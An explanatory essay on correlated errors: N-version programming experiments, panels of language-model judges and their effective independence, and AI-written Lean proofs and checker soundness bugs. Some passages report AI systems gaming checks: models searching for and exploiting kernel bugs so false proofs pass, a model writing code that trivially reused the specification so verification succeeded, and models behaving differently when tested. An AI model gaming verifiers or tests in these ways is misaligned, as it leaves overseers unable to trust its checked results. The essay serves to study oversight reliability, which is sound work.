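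Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that versions which fail in different ways don't produce a wrong result, because no wrong answer wins a majority. This objection matters more for cross-checks than for voting. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile defence system, but a railway signal can safely turn red when its programs disagree. Knight and Leveson also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same failures as before. Since each result was essentially a yes or no, this suggests that programs failing together usually got the same results wrong.

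Later evidence was mixed. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, this study also rejected independence, even though its methods were close to UCLA's and one of their critics worked on it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that less than 12% of the 61 faults in a set of 20 programs were correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing, and the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Better testing and a clearer specification can therefore remove many shared faults, but these findings don't justify assuming that programs fail independently.

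### When AI writes the programs

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, about 22 models from several companies, and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

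Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The task requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs from different companies' models made this mistake in all three languages, and 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of three, compared with a factor of 19 for the students' programs. The comparison is rough because one bad program caused more than half of the failures in the AI experiment.

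*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly older or smaller ones, on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped. The best pair of models was no more reliable than the best single model.

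Part of that shortfall has nothing to do with AI, because Nogueira and colleagues' calculation treats all tests as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even programs written by unrelated programmers would fall short of the calculated result. The gap between using one model and using several is better evidence that a common origin matters.

Learned systems therefore fail together for two of the same reasons people do, whether they write programs, forecast the weather or judge each other's answers. They share a specification, which includes the labels or scores they train on, and some inputs are hard for all of them.

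Shared training data adds a third. The students had read some of the same textbooks, but each made their own mistakes. Models trained on the same data can all learn the same error, as the weather models could from ERA5. In the example with 1% hard inputs, each program failed on a tenth of them, but not the same tenth, so a second program caught 90% of the first one's failures. If every model had instead learned the same error, all of them would fail on the same tenth. Each model would still fail once in 1,000 inputs, so its test score would be the same. But two models would also fail together once in 1,000 inputs, so comparing them would catch none of the failures.

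## Panels of language models used as judges

Knight and Leveson could score their programs automatically because they had a trusted answer for every input. Legal advice has no such answer key, since two good answers may share hardly any words. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 737 open questions to 15 language models and collected 11,055 answers, far more than their experts could grade. They had two models score each answer by comparing it with an expert's, then averaged the two scores. One of these judges was also among the 15 models being tested.

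Developers use language models as judges to grade other models, filter training data and monitor deployed systems. Because a single judge may have odd preferences, some developers ask a panel of models and take the majority verdict.

### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for a panel comes from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each judge is right with the same probability p, and the judges' mistakes are independent. If p is more than one half, the majority verdict of a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

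Adding two judges to a panel with an odd number of members can change the verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both new judges side with the minority. If each judge is right with probability p, such a change corrects a wrong verdict p/(1 − p) times as often as it overturns a right one. When p is 68%, that ratio is about 2.1. A panel of nine such judges would be right about 87% of the time, and a panel of 101 more than 99.9%.

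Everything depends on independence. The separately written programs lacked it, and language models also share much of their training data.

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a real panel of nine language models falls short of nine independent votes. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Each item had already been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli took the most common human label as the right answer. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. In a fourth test, RewardBench, it picks the better of two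 chatbot answers.

Kohli compared the panel with simulated voters who made the same kinds of mistakes independently. The simulation used the rates at which each judge gave each label for each right answer, calculated separately for items on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. It drew nine separate votes for every item and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective number of judges |
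|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the independent one, and it never did meaningfully better than its best member.

The last column is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. The formula comes from survey statistics. If every judge's errors have variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the average of k judges has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives:

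n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On MNLI the average correlation over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges reach 1.95, and a thousand more would add only about 0.6. This limit assumes that the errors of added judges are as correlated as those of the existing ones, so a judge of a really different kind could raise it.

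### What a unanimous verdict is worth

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If the judges' errors were independent, they would have been right on practically all of them. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 items, all nine gave the same wrong label.

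When all nine judges agreed, the eight extra judges added only slightly more evidence than one independent judge would have. A typical judge was right about 67.5% of the time, which is odds of roughly 2 to 1. When the other eight all agreed with it, the odds that it was right rose to 10 to 1, so by Bayes's rule their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. One independent judge of the same accuracy, with its mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, would have had a ratio of about 4.2, and eight such judges would have had a combined ratio of about 88,000.

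People also found most of the 51 items difficult. Thirty-six were in the third of items that people disagreed on most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But in 26 of the 51 cases, the models mostly answered "contradiction" where people saw none, although only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions.

Kohli tested three ways of weighting judges' votes, with mixed results. Estimating each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, while weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised it to 72.2%. The third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors were correlated, closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the correlation between judges' errors. Asking the judges to reason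 step by step raised that correlation to 0.456.

Choosing one judge from each family didn't help either. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Ambiguous items, narrow tasks and newer models

Many of these questions arguably have no right answer. If 49 people out of 100 choose one label and 48 choose another, a judge that sides with the 48 has hardly made a mistake. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from the most disputed part of each dataset, which makes the correlation look higher than it would on clear questions. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.67 independent judges, which is better but still far from nine.

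A second comparison separates ambiguity from the other causes. Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the human answers and applied the same formula. The ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The draws for any given item are independent, so the whole loss comes from some items being more disputed than others. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs. Ambiguity therefore explains a good part of the low figure for the models, but not all of it, because people kept 40% to 58% of their nominal votes and the models only 24% to 28%.

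The models in Kohli's panel are also old. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three language datasets with 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By the same formula, the 32 models were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges. This implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the older panel. Some of that increase may come from including several models per company, but there is no sign that newer models err more independently.

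Li and colleagues also avoided the problem of disputed labels by measuring how closely the share of models that picked each label matched the share of people who did, rather than choosing a right answer. The 32 models matched the human shares about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would have.

Sentence classification is a narrow task, but studies of other tasks find similar numbers. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges on three datasets of rated chatbot answers, which limits a panel to the equivalent of 2.0 independent judges or fewer. Li and colleagues tested a different panel of 32 judges on toxic internet comments and found it equivalent to 1.68 independent judges. None of these studies tested judges on long reports or large programs, where errors could be more or less varied.

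### Measuring how alike two models are

Two models can agree often because both are accurate. If each is right 90% of the time and they fail independently, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% if each is right half the time. A useful measure has to remove this effect, and researchers have done so in several ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted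 for company and architecture.

The measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models, as accurate as the real pair, would agree. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Independent models would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If the real pair agrees with probability 0.76, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Independent models score 0, and identical, fully confident models score 1.

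Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found, like Kim and colleagues, that the errors of more capable models were more alike. Neither finding proves that the models share a misconception, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and sometimes the answer key is wrong. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and good models will be marked wrong together on those questions.

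Similarity between models also distorts judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the models' real accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. Using a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the bias. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the key for others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and underrated stronger ones, because it couldn't credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

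All these figures describe pairs of judges, and pairwise figures don't determine how often a whole panel is wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong on half the items and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. If the third judge is wrong whenever exactly one of the other two is wrong, and right otherwise, the three are never all wrong together. If the third judge is instead wrong whenever the other two are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, all three are wrong together on a quarter of the items.

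In practice, correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the prediction fell short in the same way on programming tasks.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
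|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | Whether two models fail on the same items | Whether they give the same wrong answer |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Whether they give the same wrong answer | How often both are wrong |
| Similarity beyond chance | Overlap in answers, allowing for accuracy | Free-text answers, which have no fixed options |
| Share of items that every model gets wrong | Failure of the whole panel | Differences among the items on which only some fail |

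For someone who relies on a panel's agreement, the most relevant number is how often the answer is wrong when the panel agrees on it.

### A vote that lost to its best member

The Colombian law study included 305 multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge, so Manrique and colleagues could check majority votes against the correct answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to identify which one.

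Correlated errors are part of the reason, but weak models could also outvote strong ones, because the models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average was about 75%, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better to take the vote than to pick a model at random.

Some of the shared errors were due to flaws in the test. Among the questions that nearly all the models missed, two concerned a government resolution that the researchers hadn't supplied, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

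### Shared errors between two judges

The commonest arrangement is one model checking another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied it with 15 open models and five sets of true and false statements. They call it a false agreement when both models accept a false statement. If the two accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

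false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false statements are accepted by both, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Making each model slightly more accurate, so that it accepts 15% of false statements, reduces it to 6.8% even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

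Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they trained simple classifiers to read truth or falsehood from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing who made the two models.

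Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without labels, that some shared errors exist. For example, exactly one of the claims "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" is true, so two models that each accept both must share an error. After correcting for the models' habit of answering yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false agreements between text answers, depending on the dataset. It can't catch models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels they look the same as models that are right. The check therefore gives a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum.

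Finding the remaining errors is harder. A detector trained to pick out false agreements ranked a random false agreement above a random true one 82% of the time on familiar data, but only about 65% on unfamiliar datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones did better on familiar data, at 90%. Using a better judge was the most effective way to find the mistakes two weak judges shared.

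### When a panel helps

Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that checked product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed each of its members. Errors were less correlated between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

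Panels work best when their members are about equally good. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models of mixed quality. On hard questions, a majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on average. When members had similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat three attempts by the single best model by 2.7 points on average. A model asked the same question repeatedly can confidently repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that such confident errors also recur across models from different companies more often than chance would explain.

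A panel that includes some weaker judges can do better than one made up of only the most accurate. Li and colleagues tried every panel of five and seven from their 32 models. In all eight comparisons, replacing one or two of the strongest members with weaker but less similar ones raised both accuracy and diversity. The gain in accuracy was at most 2.7 points, and they measured it on the same items they had used to choose the panels, so it would probably be smaller on new items.

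A panel's disagreements can be more useful than its verdicts. On Kohli's MNLI items, accuracy was 90.9% when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when they weren't. A person who rechecked every split decision would have found about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items. Judges would split less often on easier material. The other 29 mistakes had unanimous support, so rechecking only split decisions would have missed them. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses such mistakes by checking risky unanimous approvals against outside sources.

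### Correcting a judge with human labels

Often the aim is to estimate how many answers are right overall, not to judge each one. A biased judge can do this well if its bias is known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true accuracy = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

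Here q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Both come from a sample that people have also graded. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. If it passes half of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 33%. The raw score of 50% overstates the model's accuracy by 17 points.

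The sample has to be fairly large because q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 graded answers produce a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. This example is favourable because the judge passes 30% of the answers, the same share it would pass if all of them were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For the judge that passes half the answers, their formula requires about 880 graded answers if right and wrong ones are equally common in the sample. Including more wrong answers, on which this judge is less reliable, reduces the number to about 700.

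The correction also works for a panel, which can be treated as one judge with its own q₀ and q₁. Errors the panel's members share don't invalidate the correction, because the graded sample also measures their effect. But the correction adjusts only the total, so it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

It also fails if q₀ and q₁ change. A judge that favours models like itself will pass more of their wrong answers, so rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one graded sample for several models unless there is reason to think the rates are the same. When two models are nearly tied, a small leftover bias can reverse their ranking.

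### Measuring independence before relying on agreement

The following procedure combines these results. It needs a few hundred labelled items to show whether a panel is worth using, and more to justify trusting the panel's unanimous verdicts.

1. Draw 200 to 300 items at random from the work that the panel will do, and have people label them without seeing the judges' answers. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges settled at about this sample size. Where people may reasonably disagree, collect several labels per item.
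2. Run each judge separately and record its errors. Calculate the average correlation between pairs and the effective number of judges. Kohli suggests caution when this is less than half the nominal number, which would have ruled out relying on any of the large panels described here.
3. Compare the panel with its best member, using different items from those used to choose the members. If the best member does as well, the other judges are useful mainly for flagging disputed cases.
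4. Count the errors among unanimous verdicts directly. A sample of 300 items like Kohli's would contain about 96 of these, with perhaps 9 errors, and the true error rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, people must check about 300 unanimous verdicts and find no errors, by the same bound that applies to miles driven without a death. If only a third of the items are unanimous, labelling at random would take about 900 items, so it is cheaper to run the judges first and label only the verdicts on which they agree.
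5. Repeat the measurement when a model, a prompt or the type of question changes. Mix the test items in with ordinary work, since some models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

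## AI-written proofs: what a machine check settles

Developers need judges for questions such as legal advice because nobody can write down a rule that separates right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics has such a rule. A proof is correct if every step follows from earlier ones, and a fairly small program can check that. So people can rely on a checked proof from an AI model without verifying anything about the model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. He thought slipping an invalid proof past such a checker was "virtually impossible".

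Even a perfect proof checker confirms only the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the one people wanted to prove.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many recent AI-written proofs use Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Lean treats the statement as a type, just as "whole number" is a type, and the proof as an object of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the object has that type.

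For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When an author applies this function to get a proof of B, Lean only has to check that the input is a proof of A. A long proof consists of many such steps.

A small part of Lean called the kernel makes these checks. The rest of Lean helps people and AI models write proofs, and mistakes there should do no harm, because the kernel still checks the finished proof. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

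*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that an author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. A finished proof must contain no "sorry" and add no assumptions of its own, which Lean lists as axioms. Some AI systems also separate the statement from the proof. AxiomProver, which Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang describe in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), puts the statement in one file and the attempted proof in another, so a reader who trusts the kernel can concentrate on the first file and the definitions it uses.

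### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. The model spent an average of about three hours on each result, according to Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

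The Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out questions to ask before concluding that the papers with Lean code must be right. Xena is Kevin Buzzard's project for mathematicians who are learning Lean.

A machine check doesn't settle whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper but not the conjecture.

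Mismatches can also be subtle. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks like this in ordinary notation:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

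In some fields, just reading the statement of a theorem takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no regular family. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

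That reasoning works for some errors. If the code defined one of the 26 groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it. But if a definition was too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a successful proof would not expose the mistake.

Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles, meaning Lean processes all of it without an error. This can be hard to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a full proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

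In November, many of the OpenAI papers had not yet gone through all of these tests. Buzzard had no reason to think that any would fail.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof in Lean. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted it, with no "sorry" and no added axioms. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it.

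Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel. Some proof steps take one component out of a compound object, and in certain definitions the kernel didn't check that the object was of the right kind. A carefully built proof could use this to pass off one kind of object as another and derive a contradiction. Brossard used this method to prove that 0 = 1, but it can prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

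Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, submitted a fix on the day of Gopinathan's report. According to the July release notes of Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the same bug. Nanoda accepted the false theorem too, because Kumar's proof exploited a second, unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed only very recently.

Other faults soon came to light. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to attack the kernel and reported three more ways to prove a contradiction. The September release notes of Lean (2026) describe them and the repairs:

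| Fault in Lean | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| July: the kernel did not check what kind of object it took a component from | nanoda accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
| September: the kernel's answer on whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| September: the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not tell what kind of object it had | nanoda accepted the false proof; another checker, lean4lean, probably lacks the fault |
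| September: a counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory | Checkers not built on Lean's own runtime were unaffected |

The three September faults require a deliberately built input, and Kumar's disproof was also deliberate. Such faults pose little risk to mathematicians checking their own honest work. They matter when a proof's author might exploit them, as an AI model trying to get a proof accepted might.

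### Searching for anything that passes

*Calabi-Yau at 50* calls Lean's compiler an "incorruptible referee" and observes that this makes mathematics a good setting for training AI by trial and error. But a system trained this way is rewarded for any proof that compiles, even one that compiles only because of a bug in the kernel. De Moura commented after the July incident that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

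Search changes how much the agreement of two checkers is worth. Suppose that one false proof in a million gets past the first checker, one in a million gets past the second, and the two fail independently. The chance that a random false proof gets past both is then one in a trillion. If an author tries N false proofs and q is the chance that each one passes, then:

P(at least one false proof passes) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

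A mathematician's single honest mistake has a one in a trillion chance of passing both checkers, but a search that tries a trillion false proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one past them. The search therefore raises P(agree if wrong), the denominator of the likelihood ratio, from almost zero to more than one half, even though the checkers are the same.

A targeted search can look for a weakness in each checker separately and then build a proof that exploits both. Each weakness takes about a million attempts to find, so the search needs about two million attempts instead of a trillion. Someone who chooses the input this way can trigger two unrelated bugs at once, which a random input seldom does. Kumar's proof combined two bugs in this way.

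A second checker still helps because a checker, unlike a language model, can be completely sound, meaning that q is zero and no amount of searching will produce a false proof that passes. If several checkers accept a proof, the theorem holds as long as at least one of them is sound. Orzack and Sober give the same condition for trusting agreement between models, but it is more realistic here because a proof checker is small enough for people to study all of its code or even prove it correct.

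Separate checkers also make an attack easier to block. Kumar's proof needed both bugs, so repairing either checker was enough to block it. The proof remains available, and anyone can rerun it through a repaired kernel or a new checker. Brossard recommends rechecking existing proofs this way wherever security depends on them. Lean's developers plan to invest in more independent checkers.

Keeping one checker out of the search would also help. If an AI model gets feedback only from Lean's kernel, a second checker works like a held-out test. The model may find a bug in the kernel, but it has had no chance to search for one in the hidden checker. This protection weakens each time the developers let the model try again after the hidden checker rejects a proof.

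### Two readings of the same text

A sound kernel does not ensure that the formal statement means what the original text meant. One way to check is to have two models translate the text separately and see whether the translations agree. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested this method on eligibility rules for clinical trials.

The study used 96 trial documents and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One model, the Specifier, turned the numerical conditions in each document into a formal specification. A second model, the Implementer, read the same document and wrote a program to decide whether a patient was eligible. It also received the names of the quantities in the specification, such as age, but not the limits the Specifier had written for them. Dafny then tried to prove that the program and the specification gave the same answer for every possible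 patient. If one model had written "age over 18" and the other "age 18 or over", the proof would fail because the two give different answers for patients aged exactly 18.

An earlier version of the experiment gave both models the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text. Dafny proved agreement at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. Maji recognised that this was no evidence of a correct translation, since the models had nothing left to disagree about. When each model had to read the text for itself, the results were much worse:

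| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | One missed conditions | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages leave out documents for which a model produced nothing usable. Agreement also fell as the rules became longer. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two readings agreed on 79% of documents with one to three conditions, but on only 2 of the 13 documents with eight or more.

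Maji's design produced some of this disagreement. The Specifier had to read the text literally, while the Implementer had to work out what the doctors intended and could infer limits that the text only implied. Given the phrase "adult patients", the Specifier might record nothing and the Implementer an age of at least 18. Each model also had only one attempt. The figures therefore don't measure how often two models with identical instructions would disagree. There was also no answer key, so nobody can tell which model was right when they differed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

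Two of the apparent agreements were worthless. In one, the Implementer noted in a comment that it had found no numerical limits, then wrote a program that called the Specifier's formula, so Dafny proved only that the formula agreed with itself. In the other, the specification contained conditions that no patient could meet. Maji found the first by searching the code for this shortcut and the second by deliberately changing the specification and checking that Dafny detected the changes.

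Published specifications can be wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified programs in Lean. The audit found arguable errors in the specifications of 80 of its 161 problems. A model could prove that its program meets one of these specifications and still have written the wrong program.

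### The theorem and the written argument

A paper that comes with Lean code contains two proofs, one in prose and one in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the prose proof can be wrong even if Lean's kernel accepts the Lean proof. This can happen even when the theorem's statement has been translated correctly into Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a wrong proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The Lean proof established the theorem, but the original proof was still wrong.

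The same kind of mismatch occurs in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs the first m + 5, so it is weaker. A later bound on the effects of pressure differs more, because the Lean version involves an additional quantity and has a different proof.

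Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. These mismatches hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so they have a fifth extra derivative, and the kernel accepted the main theorem with the weaker bound.

The mismatches matter more to mathematicians who want to use the paper. Someone who cites the lemma with four extra derivatives is relying on the written argument, because the Lean results that Bastounis and colleagues examined don't prove that lemma. People also read proofs to learn methods they can apply elsewhere. Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

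One reply is that the Lean proof and the written proof have different purposes. Ono and Zhang write that Lean files are meant to pass a type-checker, while a paper is meant to convey ideas to people. On this view, referees should still read the paper, because the Lean code answers only one of their questions. Another response is to make the two proofs more alike. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that instructs the model to follow the structure of the written proof where it can. This should reduce the mismatches, but the kernel can't check whether the model did so.

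Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every n, the number doesn't exist and the text is faulty. But in Lean, the usual way to write "the smallest member of this set" gives 0 when the set is empty, so the translation compiles and no longer contains the mistake. Deciding in general whether such a number exists is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve.

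This result covers all possible texts and doesn't establish how often a translator will go wrong on ordinary ones. Human translators have no general method for such cases either. The practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. All of the code had compiled, and Meta had counted 56% of the book's target statements as translated, but he couldn't find one without a fatal error.

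### Proofs about 123 software libraries

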